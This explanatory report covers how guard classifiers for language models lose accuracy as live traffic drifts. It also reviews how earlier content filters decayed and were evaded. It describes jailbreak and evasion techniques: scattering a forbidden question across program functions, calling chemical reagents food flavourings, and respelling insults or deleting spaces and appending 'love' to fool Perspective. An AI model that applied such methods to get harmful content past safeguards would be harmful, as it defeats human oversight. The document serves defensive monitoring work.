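# Drift in user traffic after deployment of language-model safety classifiers

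## What a guard classifier sees and what it means for traffic to drift

A guard classifier is a model, separate from a language-model assistant, that labels prompts, responses or an agent's actions as allowed or not under a written policy. Companies use these classifiers to stop their assistants from helping with, for example, biological weapons or computer intrusion, and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safeguards. The developer trains and tests the classifier on examples gathered or generated before launch. After launch, the classifier labels its traffic, the stream of live items that reach it, which changes over time. Drift is a change in this traffic, or in the correct labels for it, after training. A classifier can lose a good part of its accuracy through drift without any server faults or complaints, so an operator has to check its accuracy directly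 to know whether it still works.

### Prompts, responses and actions

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes the simplest arrangement, in which the application sends each prompt and its response to the classifier, the classifier labels the pair safe or unsafe, and the application passes or blocks it. Deployed systems usually split this work between two classifiers. An input classifier reads the prompt before the assistant answers, and an output classifier reads the answer as the assistant produces it and can stop it partway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses both and trains them on synthetic text generated from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content that the developer can update when a new threat appears.

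An input classifier or an output classifier alone can miss attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some attackers scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a program, so the input classifier received only fragments. Others had the assistant refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, so the text looked harmless to the output classifier. The researchers, all at Anthropic, replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which judges the response together with the prompt that produced it.

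When a model acts as an agent, running commands and using tools on a user's behalf, a classifier may also check its actions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier can decide whether to approve each risky command in place of a human. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The engineers strip out the agent's own prose, which could lead the classifier to a bad decision. They also remove tool outputs, the text an agent receives from web pages, files, programs and other tools. A separate probe scans those outputs for planted instructions. The action classifier does not check file reads or edits inside the project folder.

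"Traffic" therefore means something different for each classifier, even within one product. A wave of hostile web pages changes the probe's inputs immediately, but it changes the action classifier's inputs only once the agent begins to act differently. An engineer who lengthens the list of pre-approved commands also changes the action classifier's traffic, even if no user does anything unusual.

### From a score to a consequence

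Guard classifiers commonly produce a score that rises with the estimated chance that an item breaks the policy. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags whatever scores above it. A lower threshold flags more harmful items but also more harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for several of their systems so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

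Many systems chain two thresholds to save money. In the production version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a linear probe scores every exchange. The probe is a very small classifier that uses the assistant's internal activations (the numbers the assistant computes while it writes) instead of the text. When its score passes a first threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, the system runs a larger, separate classifier and combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the larger classifier at 0.45. Only the combined score can lead to a refusal, and it did so for 0.05% of queries.

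A flagged request is not always refused. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, requests that its classifiers flagged as concerning cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the copying of the model's abilities were answered instead by Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. This substitution is called a fallback. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier can decline a request before any output or partway through it. Some policy categories have no recommended fallback, so the refusal stands. After a fallback, the interface can also send later turns of the same conversation straight to the substitute model for about an hour, so one flag may determine which model answers a dozen messages.

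In Claude Code, the agent receives each block as a message with an instruction to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the human. Other systems involve people more directly in the decision. OpenAI (2025), for example, describes a combination of automated systems and human review to identify and block harmful material. The threshold an operator chooses depends on what happens after a flag. An operator can flag freely if a wrong flag leads only to a retry or a slightly weaker answer, but has reason to flag more sparingly if it locks out a paying customer.

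### Three ways to count errors

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

Reducing false positives can increase misses, as happened with Claude Code's action classifier. Its fast first stage, which Anthropic instructed to err on the side of blocking, had a false-positive rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. Adding a slower second stage that re-examines flagged actions cut the false-positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The false-positive rate was measured on 10,000 real tool calls, but the miss rate on only 52 dangerous actions, because the agent had to attempt each one in a real session and someone had to capture and label it. Nine misses out of 52 are consistent with a true miss rate of roughly 9% to 30%.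 Nearly every guard classifier has the same imbalance, with plentiful harmless examples and few real harmful ones.

Published rates also use different denominators. The 0.05% from Cunningham and colleagues is a share of all queries, harmful or not, so it is a flag rate and not a false-positive rate. Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions, where a session is a whole conversation that may contain hundreds of requests. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how long the sessions are and how the flags cluster.

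### Covariate, prevalence and concept shift

If x is the input the classifier receives and y is its right label under the policy, the traffic on a given day has a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the frequency of each combination of input and right label. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that researchers had been using half a dozen names for changes in this distribution, sometimes with contradictory definitions, and proposed a common scheme. The scheme is based on two ways of factoring the joint distribution, p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y).

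Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. The mix of inputs changes, but each input keeps the same correct label. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that from 14 August 2026 new sessions on several subscription plans would run with the action classifier switched on. Previously, users had to opt in. People who never opted in presumably work on different projects and phrase their instructions differently, but a force-push that nobody authorised is still wrong.

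Prevalence shift is a change in p(y), the share of harmful items. Under the strict definition, p(x|y) stays fixed, so harmful and harmless items each look the way they did before and only the mixture differs. Suppose an operator closes a batch of abusive accounts and the harmful share of requests halves, but the remaining attacks resemble the ones that were removed. The miss rate and the false-positive rate stay the same, but precision falls.

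Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), so that the same input now has a different correct label. For a guard classifier, the usual cause is a rewritten policy. Sandoval and Topcu tested a clause under which an assistant violates the policy by agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its reply contains nothing harmful. Two of their three classifiers had not been trained on such a rule, and on one dataset their detection rate for violations of it was about twelve percentage points lower than for the clauses they had been trained to enforce. Adopting this clause after launch would immediately create that gap, even if user behavior stayed the same.

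Because p(x) is a mixture of harmless and harmful inputs, any change in their proportions also changes p(x). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that some cases satisfy the definitions of both covariate shift and prevalence shift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) adds that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two. An operator who sees the inputs change therefore needs fresh labels or some outside knowledge, such as what the product team launched that week, to tell which kind of shift occurred.

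The distinction matters because different kinds of shift need different repairs. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied systems that abstain when they are not confident enough to answer. In one test on user queries, when queries outside the system's scope rose to 30% of the traffic, the share of accepted answers that were correct fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the old data to match the new proportions brought it back to 93.5%, though the system then accepted only 45.5% of queries. No such repair worked for concept shift. If p(x) has not changed, the inputs show no sign of the problem and provide no basis for reweighting. Even a shift of 5% in severity required fresh labels to correct and roughly halved the share of queries the system would accept.

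The distributions p(x) and p(y|x) can also change together. This does not look rare for guard classifiers, because a company that launches a new product tends to send the classifier a new kind of text along with a new rule for judging it. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention this case but set it aside because they considered it rare and, in 2012, impossible to solve.

### Differences that exist on the first day

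Some of the gap between a classifier's test results and its live performance comes from pre-launch mismatch, where the test data never matched the traffic, rather than from change over time. Moreno-Torres and colleagues make the same distinction when they separate biased sampling from changing environments, a category in which they include adversarial problems.

Cunningham and colleagues set an older two-classifier system and the newer exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the older system refused 0.073% and the newer one 0.038%. Someone who compared the WildChat rate with a production rate measured six months after launch might have wrongly concluded that traffic had become more benign, when the difference had existed from the start. These rates also don't measure how many harmful exchanges the classifiers missed.

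Attack test sets are much less like real traffic. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) evaluated jailbreak detectors on one collection in which 55% of the items were attacks and another in which 97% were. Such sets are reasonable for measuring miss rates because they contain many attacks, but precision measured on them is almost meaningless. A classifier that flagged every item would have 97% precision on the second collection, but 0.1% on traffic where one request in a thousand is harmful.

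An operator needs a baseline from the live system to tell mismatch from drift. A shadow deployment, which runs a new classifier on live traffic without acting on its verdicts, can supply a baseline flag rate before launch. Cunningham and colleagues ran theirs through December 2025.

### One day of traffic, before and after

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful and 999,000 are harmless. At launch, the classifier misses 5% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Some months later, after the traffic has drifted, it misses 20% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

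| | At launch | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 950 | 800 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 999 | 4,995 |
| All flags | 1,949 | 5,795 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 200 |
| Precision | 49% | 14% |

Even at launch, with error rates that most engineers would be pleased with, half of the flags are wrong. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, and a tenth of a per cent of a very large group is about as many as 95% of a very small one. If π stands for the harmful share, m for the miss rate and f for the false-positive rate, then

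$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}$$

and when π is tiny, f dominates the result.

After drift, the classifier misses four times as many harmful requests and flags five times as many harmless users. But the total number of flags has nearly tripled, so the service would look better protected on a dashboard that counts blocks. The count alone cannot show whether the classifier is catching a surge of attacks or getting worse. If harmful requests had risen to about 5,050 a day while both error rates stayed at their launch values, the system would also have flagged about 5,800 requests, and more than 80% of those flags would have been right.

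The daily flag count also changes little when only the miss rate worsens. If the miss rate rises to 20% and the false-positive rate stays at 0.1%, daily flags fall from 1,949 to 1,799, an 8% drop that an ordinary weekend could also cause. Precision misleads too. In the earlier case of the closed accounts, where the harmful share halves and the classifier performs exactly as before, precision falls from 49% to 32%, even though the number of harmful requests getting through each day drops from 50 to 25.

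### Why nobody sees a miss

Sandoval and Topcu point out that a "safe" verdict can be wrong only by letting a violation through, and that the violation then passes with the rest of the allowed traffic without changing the block count. In the logs it looks like any other answered request. Unlike a failing web server, which returns an error, a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% returns verdicts in the same format and at the same speed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, observes that such a classifier produces no error signal until true labels arrive, and that because labels typically do not arrive in real time in production, periodic offline tests may find the problem only after days or weeks.

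Users have more reason to report false positives than false negatives. Anthropic tells Fable 5 users whenever a fallback occurs, so a biologist whose harmless question went to the weaker model has good reason to complain, while someone who wanted help with an attack and received it does not. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention a related difficulty for lenders, whose rejected applicants never become data for the next model. For a guard classifier, the missing data concerns the traffic it lets through, which is almost all of it.

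The classifier's confidence is a poor substitute for labels. Majhi and colleagues trained low-compute classifiers on word and character frequencies and tested them on attacks from unfamiliar sources. The classifiers confidently scored 72% of these attacks as benign. A chained system would not have passed those attacks to its stronger second stage, and a reviewer who checked only borderline cases would also have missed them.

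*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports something similar for classifiers that work from embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents a text. Disturbances of only 1% to 2% made the classifiers fail and their confidence meaningless. The disturbances were artificial noise, and the paper only conjectures that real model updates would do more damage. Still, it identifies a weakness in any classifier that reads the assistant's internals, because a new version of the assistant can change x for every request even if users keep typing the same words.

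Keeping the data helps, and Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar capability, partly to find new attacks and false positives. But stored traffic has no labels. In the example, about one passed request in 20,000 is harmful on launch day and about one in 5,000 after drift, so a reviewer who read a thousand passed requests at random would most likely find no harmful ones in either case. Statistical alarms can detect that inputs or scores have shifted, but they don't measure how many harmful requests the classifier missed. Estimating that requires deliberately sampling and labeling the requests it passed.

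Changes in traffic come from three sources. Ordinary users change it without meaning to, as new people arrive with other languages, subjects and habits. Companies change it when their products and agents send long documents, tool outputs or automated actions through a classifier built for chat. Attackers change it on purpose, by trying variations until one gets through and sharing the wording that worked.

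## How earlier content filters decayed and were evaded

Newspapers and social networks ran automatic filters for spam, abuse and toxic language for years before anyone put a guard classifier in front of a language model. Two separate processes made those filters less accurate: decay, in which language and topics change while the filter stays the same, and evasion, in which people change their wording because of the filter.

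A filter decays when the distribution of its inputs, p(x), shifts for reasons unrelated to the filter. In evasion, the harmful part of p(x) depends on the filter, because writers look for wording that gets a low score. Retraining on fresh data fixes decay until the news changes again, but a fix for evasion gives evaders a reason to change their wording again. Both are usually covariate shift, since an insult that names a new politician or uses a new spelling is still an insult.

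### A German newspaper's comments

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, measured decay on 256,173 reader comments that one of Germany's largest newspapers received between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators read every comment before publication and rejected 16,850 of them, about one in fifteen. The data is unusually good because it includes the rejected comments, which researchers who scrape a public website never see.

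Justen and colleagues trained two classifiers on equal amounts of data and tested both on comments from November 2019 to June 2020. They trained one only on comments posted before the test period, and the other on comments drawn at random from all twenty months, including the test months. No comment appeared in both training and test data. The random draw imitates the usual way of testing a classifier, in which the developer shuffles a dataset and sets part of it aside. They scored both classifiers with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines precision with the share of abusive comments found. The classifier trained on the random draw reached 0.632, and the one trained only on earlier comments reached 0.590.

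The gap between the two classifiers jumped in March, from an average of about 0.04 between November and February to about 0.10 between March and June. The time-ordered classifier scored 0.641 in January 2020, 0.525 in March and 0.473 in June. The cause was new vocabulary, as "corona" appeared 123 times in the comments of January and February and 3,019 times in those of March and April. The classifiers worked from the frequencies of 3,000 common words and word pairs, so they could not use a word that was missing from the training data.

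The randomly trained classifier also got worse, falling from 0.693 in November to 0.572 in June. Justen and colleagues suggest this happened because only about a third of its training data came from the test months. Later comments may also have been harder to judge. And because the labels are the moderators' own decisions, a change in how strictly they moderated during the pandemic would have produced the same kind of loss, through concept shift rather than a change in the comments' language. The researchers think changes in language are the likelier explanation, but the data fit both.

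In a second test, the researchers split the twenty months into five four-month blocks, reduced each to 5,007 comments, trained a classifier on each block and tested it on all the others. F1 dropped by as much as 0.31 on later blocks but little or not at all on earlier ones, perhaps because news stories build on previous stories and keep their vocabulary. The researchers conclude that performance can degrade significantly in as little as four months. The 0.31 drop shows that a filter's operator may get little warning, but it is a worst case, from small training sets and a period that ended in a pandemic, so it is a poor guide to an ordinary quarter.

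### Where the loss was small

The drop in classifier performance on newer posts varied widely across other collections of abusive posts. In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) sorted each of five collections, in four languages, by date. They trained classifiers on the oldest 70% of posts, tested them on the newest 15%, and compared the results with those from a random split. The table gives the F1 score (0 to 100) of the best classifier for each collection.

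| Collection | Period covered | F1, random split | F1, time-ordered split | Abusive posts missed, random split | Abusive posts missed, time-ordered split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets, sexism and racism | 33 months | 87.6 | 74.7 | 16.0% | 59.8% |
| Italian tweets, hatred of immigrants, Roma and Muslims | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 | 49.6% | 68.6% |
| Chinese Weibo comments, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 | 35.8% | 25.2% |
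| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 | 45.0% | 57.6% |
| English tweets, general abuse | 10 days | 92.1 | 91.4 | 16.2% | 22.6% |

Three of the five collections lost less than one point of F1. One of those spans only ten days, too short to show much decay, but another, the Chinese collection, spans eight years. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference in decay mainly to topics. In the English collection on sexism and racism, most of the abuse in the newest posts concerned contestants on *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show that the collectors had used as a search term. The human annotators knew who the contestants were, but their names were not in the classifier's training data, and it often labelled the abuse harmless unless the tweet also contained a gendered word. The Chinese collectors had searched for general terms such as "feminism", and the newest comments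 they gathered contained few references to particular events.

Some of the measured decay therefore comes from how researchers gathered the data. A live filter receives whatever users write, including posts about next month's television shows, so a collection built from general search terms probably understates how much the filter will decay, and one built around a single show probably overstates it.

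Average scores also hide missed detections, the errors that matter most here. On the Spanish tweets, the miss rate rose from 45% to 58% because the classifier flagged tweets less readily, but F1 barely moved because its flags were more often right. On the English tweets about sexism and racism, the miss rate rose from 16% to 60% while the false-positive rate fell from 8.4% to 2.6%, so an operator who tracked only complaints about wrongly flagged tweets would have thought the filter was improving.

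Jin and colleagues also tried to make a classifier hold up better over time by deleting topic-specific words from the data. The gap between the two splits shrank from 12.9 points to 9.7, but F1 on the newest posts also fell, from 74.7 to 72.1, so the smaller gap did not reflect a better classifier.

The researchers prompted a general-purpose language model with 30 billion parameters to judge the same tweets, without training it on them, and its performance did not decline. It scored 71.5 on the newest posts and 64.3 on the random selection. The researchers attributed the difference to cruder language in the newest posts, 8.4% of which contained a swear word, compared with 5.6% of the random selection. The specialised classifier still scored slightly higher after its decay, at 74.7.

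Most of this evidence concerns small classifiers that predate current language models. *Hatevolution* (2025) likewise notes that earlier attempts to build time-sensitive hate-speech detectors all used either models of the BERT generation (small language models from around 2018) or no neural network at all. Guard classifiers built on large language models have larger vocabularies and more world knowledge, so they may well decay more slowly when the news changes, but they still lack information about events after their training.

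Adding more training data of the same age does little to help. Florio and colleagues (2020) trained two classifiers on 4,000 Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them each month from September 2018 to February 2019. According to Justen and colleagues, the classifiers' F1 scores fell by 0.227 and 0.284 within those six months. Jin and colleagues report that training data from closer to the test period greatly improved Florio's results, but a larger training set alone did not.

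### Nine sentences and the Perspective API

The best-documented case of evasion is Perspective, a service that Google and its Jigsaw unit launched in February 2017 to score how "toxic" a comment is. They had taken millions of comments from publishers and asked panels of ten people to rate them. *The New York Times* planned to use Perspective for a first pass over its readers' comments.

Within weeks of the release of Google's Perspective API, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) showed how to evade it in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*. They took nine sentences that scored between 79% and 91% on Perspective's own demonstration page and altered the offensive words by repeating or swapping letters or by inserting dots and spaces. The insults were still recognisable to readers, but the scores fell to between 2% and 20%. The researchers had no access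 to the model or its training data and typed variations until one worked. A respelling that worked in one sentence tended to work in others, so an abuser could compile a dictionary of respellings once and reuse it. Perspective also flagged sentences that weren't insulting. Adding "not" to the insults reversed their meaning but left the scores between 65% and 84%.

A year later, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tested the same nine sentences with the same respellings in *All You Need is "Love"* and found that most of the respellings no longer worked. They then tried a new trick, deleting every space and adding the word "love" at the end.

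| Sentence | As written, 2017 | Respelled, 2017 | As written, 2018 | Same respelling, 2018 | No spaces plus "love", 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's stupid and wrong" | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| "They are stupid and ignorant with no class" | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| "If they voted for Hilary they are idiots" | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| "Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron" | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

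Perspective labelled anything scoring below 0.40 as unlikely to be toxic, and all nine sentences ended up below that threshold. Nine sentences are too few to estimate a miss rate on real comments, but they show that after an update had blocked one way of evading the filter, a slightly different way still worked.

Gröndahl and colleagues also tested seven research classifiers, and the results depended heavily on how each one read text. Five split text into words, and the "love" attack brought their F1 to 0.01 or less because they read a sentence without spaces as one unknown word. The other two read sequences of characters and fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. Retraining on altered copies of the training data worked well against some attacks. When numbers replaced letters, one word-based classifier dropped from 0.70 to 0.19, and retraining restored it to 0.71. When spaces were deleted, the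 same retraining left F1 at only 0.02, since every sentence became its own new word. Whether retraining on attacks helps thus depends on whether the classifier can represent what the attacks have in common.

### When the score of a fixed text changes

Scores also changed because the supplier replaced the model, which is a separate cause from decay or evasion. Eight of the nine original sentences, which nobody had altered, scored higher in 2018 than in 2017. A publisher with a threshold of 0.85 would have flagged five of the nine in February 2017 and all nine a year later, with no change in its readers or settings.

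Some of these updates were clear improvements. Perspective at first gave high scores to harmless comments that mentioned race, religion or gender, because most training comments containing such words were toxic. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) describes large improvements over the service's first three years, although its audit still found results the researchers considered worrying. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, built a new set of difficult sentences after another update in 2022 and again found shortcomings in several categories.

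Researchers had also begun using Perspective to measure the toxicity of language models. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used a newer version of Perspective to rescore the outputs of models that HELM, a well-known benchmark, had compared. The models' ranking changed even though their outputs were the same. An operator who buys a guard classifier as a service faces the same risk, because a supplier's update can change the flag rate overnight and look like drift in the traffic.

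The updates did not fix every weakness. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that Perspective had not significantly improved since Hosseini's paper. That claim is too sweeping for respelled insults, given the scores from 2018. But *Not-in-Perspective* is about negated phrases, and it is plausible that the old failure survived there.

Jigsaw will shut Perspective down after 31 December 2026 and will not help its users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and fewer people need a standalone tool of this kind. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau, et al., 2026) draws lessons from the closure for researchers who rely on such a service for measurement. Once the service is off, nobody will be able to rescore old texts to check a published result.

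### Respelled hashtags and algospeak

Hosseini and Gröndahl showed that attackers could evade filters, and ordinary Instagram users did so in practice. After Instagram banned certain hashtags used to share content promoting eating disorders, users respelled them. A Georgia Tech team that included Stevie Chancellor studied the variants, one of which, "#thyghgapp", appears in the title of its paper. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), posts under the respelled tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community did.

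The university's headline also says that the bans made matters worse, which is harder to establish. The people most committed to the content may have been the ones who bothered to respell the tags. If so, the ban separated them from the rest without making anyone more ill. Chancellor proposed leaving the tags searchable and having the results page link to organisations that could help.

Users kept respelling words after the first round. In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) examined more than two million Instagram posts from this community and found that variant spellings became more frequent over time. They also note that unusual spelling helps a community build solidarity and distinguish itself from outsiders. Users may therefore adopt a new spelling to get past a filter and keep it as a sign of membership, even if the company later lifts the ban.

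"Algospeak" is coded vocabulary, such as "unalive" for "kill", that users adopt because they believe a platform's algorithm penalises the plain words. People used such substitutions before the term existed. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) describes research from 2015 on political activists in China, who replaced censored keywords on Weibo with homophones written in different characters. A filter that matched only the original keywords would miss these substitutes.

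Algospeak makes new data harder to label because people also use it in harmless posts. Someone who describes a friend's suicide may write "unalive" to keep the post visible. If a developer collects examples of the new word mainly from harmful posts, the retrained classifier may learn to treat the word itself as a sign of harm, much as Perspective did with the names of religions. Harmless evasion, like that of the activists on Weibo, can look the same in the traffic as harmful use.

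### Reaction speed as a measure

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes attacks on Facebook by phishers, fraudsters and spammers who had full-time skilled staff, stocks of hijacked accounts and access to worldwide networks of infected computers. By March 2011, Facebook's defence system was running 25 billion checks a day on what users read and wrote.

They divide the contest into four phases. In the Attack phase, the attackers operate undetected. In the Detect phase, the defenders have noticed the attack but are still preparing a response. The Defense phase lasts from when the response takes effect until the attackers realise they are being blocked. In the Mutate phase, the attackers work out a way around the response, and the cycle starts again. The attackers control Attack and Detect, so the defenders try to shorten them and to prolong Defense and Mutate.

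One phishing campaign went through the cycle several times. The phishers began with predictable subject lines, which Facebook could filter easily. They then broke up the text with punctuation, formatting code and images. Facebook responded by using signals that did not depend on the wording, such as user reports and senders' network addresses. This forced the phishers to send their messages through infected computers around the world, which is harder than editing a subject line. Stein and colleagues conclude that defenders should rely on the features that are hardest for an attacker to change, even if other features would make the classifier more accurate today.

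They also argue that detecting and responding to an attack quickly can matter more than precision or the share of attacks caught. In their example, a 2% false-positive rate today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, is better than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000.

The same reasoning applies to a guard classifier. Suppose a new jailbreak gets 100 harmful requests a day past it. If a rough fix takes two days and stops 80% of them, 200 requests get through before it is ready and 20 a day afterward. If a careful fix takes two weeks and stops 95%, 1,400 get through before it is ready and 5 a day afterward. The two totals are equal on day 78, and only after that has the careful fix let fewer requests through. By then the attackers may well be using another method.

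Two of Facebook's advantages are weaker for a guard classifier. Stein and colleagues relied heavily on users to mark messages as spam. This works for phishing because the recipient is the victim, but someone who receives a harmful answer has usually asked for it. Facebook could also hide its response by showing suspected phishers their own messages as if they had been sent, though nobody else could see them. An attacker who sees a refusal, or a notice that a weaker model has taken over, learns that the wording failed, so the Defense phase lasts only seconds.

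### What to expect from a guard classifier

A developer should expect a random test split to overstate future performance, but can't predict by how much from these older studies. The loss ranged from almost nothing on eight years of Chinese comments to nearly 13 points on 33 months of English tweets. Testing on the newest data is easy for a newspaper, whose comments all have dates, but harder for a guard classifier whose developer generated the training examples from a written policy, as Anthropic did for its constitutional classifiers. Such examples have no meaningful dates, and a random split of them mostly tests whether the classifier recognises more text from the same generator. Only text from after the training data was complete can be used to estimate future performance.

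Evaders will probably also learn from being blocked, and learn faster than they did on Facebook, because they see each verdict at once. Their tricks will differ, since deleting spaces and swapping letters is less effective against a classifier built on a large language model that can read the altered text. But Hosseini's method of trying variations and keeping what works requires no knowledge of the classifier, and it works on any system that answers promptly and lets the user try again.

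There is less evidence that old attacks return. Stein and colleagues say that the phishing campaign they defeated had successors "all the time". They also describe chain letters that leave Facebook, change and come back, though most people who forward them are not trying to evade a filter. The record does support the claim that an old weakness can outlast many updates, as the one involving negated insults appears to have done for nine years.

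A common remedy for decay is to retrain on recent data and discard the old. Justen and colleagues found that classifiers trained on newer data still performed well on older comments, so discarding old data probably does little harm for ordinary language. However, an attacker can choose an old trick because the recent data no longer contains it. Old attacks therefore need to stay at least in the test set after they disappear from the traffic.

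## New users and new languages

Ordinary users change a guard classifier's traffic without trying to evade it. People on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a year later, by which time the mix of subjects and countries had also changed. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. They excluded banned accounts, deleted conversations and users who had opted out of sharing messages for training. The sample is therefore a good guide to harmless traffic, where false positives arise, but a poor guide to misuse.

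This study and the other usage studies below measured what people ask for. None of them ran a guard classifier over the messages, so any effect on a classifier's errors is an inference from the usage data.

### More personal requests

Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% to 73%. Over roughly the same year, requests for technical help fell from 12% of messages to about 5%, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the falling share of work messages mainly to existing users changing their habits, so it would have fallen even without new users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first four weeks.

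Claude's traffic moved the same way over a shorter period. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Some of this change was temporary, because students in several countries were on holiday during the February sample. The September 2025 *Anthropic Economic Index report* had found a rise in educational tasks from 9.3% to 12.4%.

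The mix also changes within a week. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), personal use accounts for about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more about medical problems, emotional difficulties and investments. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. An operator who compares a Saturday's flag rate with a Tuesday's may mistake a regular weekly change for drift.

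As personal use grows, a guard classifier probably receives more harmless requests that resemble prohibited ones. Someone asking whether a parent's two painkillers are dangerous together writes much the same words as someone planning self-harm. Classifiers that screen for biological weapons would also receive more questions about infections and medicines. Screening chat for computer intrusion may become easier, since a smaller share of messages concerns code.

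Personal requests also tend to include more detail about the user's life. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, which has the same title as the OpenAI study, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 paid volunteers in four countries. One of the two read 400 conversations in which users had expressed feelings or reflections, and they report that nearly all of these also contained a request. One user, for example, listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. If a developer trained a classifier mostly on short, bare questions, its training data would include few messages like these.

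The share of conversations that software labelled expressive rose by 13.7 percentage points between each user's first three active months and last three. The share itself is less certain than the fact that it rose, because human checkers confirmed only 35% of the expressive labels.

### Other people, other countries

In the first months after ChatGPT's launch, about 80% of the active users whose first names suggested a gender had typically masculine names. By June 2025 that share was 48%. Users with typically feminine names sent relatively more requests for writing and practical guidance, and those with typically masculine names sent more technical questions. This shift probably again changes the mix of harmless subjects a classifier receives, but no study has compared a classifier's error rates for men and women.

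Traffic is also shifting towards older users. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages from users over 35 rose in nearly every country in the year to mid-2026, and by more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's sample, users over 35 asked relatively more about money, careers and public affairs, so innocent questions would probably reach classifiers for fraud or election manipulation more often. This shift could go much further. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* estimates from web traffic that over half of people aged 25 to 34 used the chatbots in February 2026, but only about 8% of those aged 65 and over.

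One company's usage figures are a weak basis for predicting another's traffic. ChatGPT has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists the Dominican Republic, Haiti and Japan as the countries that rose most in its ranking of messages per person that quarter. Over a similar period, Claude's use became slightly more concentrated, as the top twenty countries' share of population-adjusted use rose from 45% to 48%. In September 2025, Anthropic found that Nigeria used Claude at a fifth of the rate expected for its population, and Singapore at 4.6 times the expected rate.

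Traffic from new countries covers different topics. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's Pakistani sample, at 7.2% of conversations, and religious questions were prominent there and in Nigeria. Translation may be awkward for a guard classifier because the user often did not write the text, as when someone pastes in a threatening message to find out what it means.

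By June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users wrote mainly in a language other than English. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic were the most common of these, but Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had grown the most in relative terms since July 2023. In India, 88.6% of conversations in which users delegated a task were in English, compared with 68.7% of expressive ones. Within a topic, the median gap is only 0.8 percentage points, so people mostly switch languages because they are discussing something else. The personal conversations that are hardest to judge are therefore more often in languages that guard classifiers handle less well.

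### Accuracy outside English

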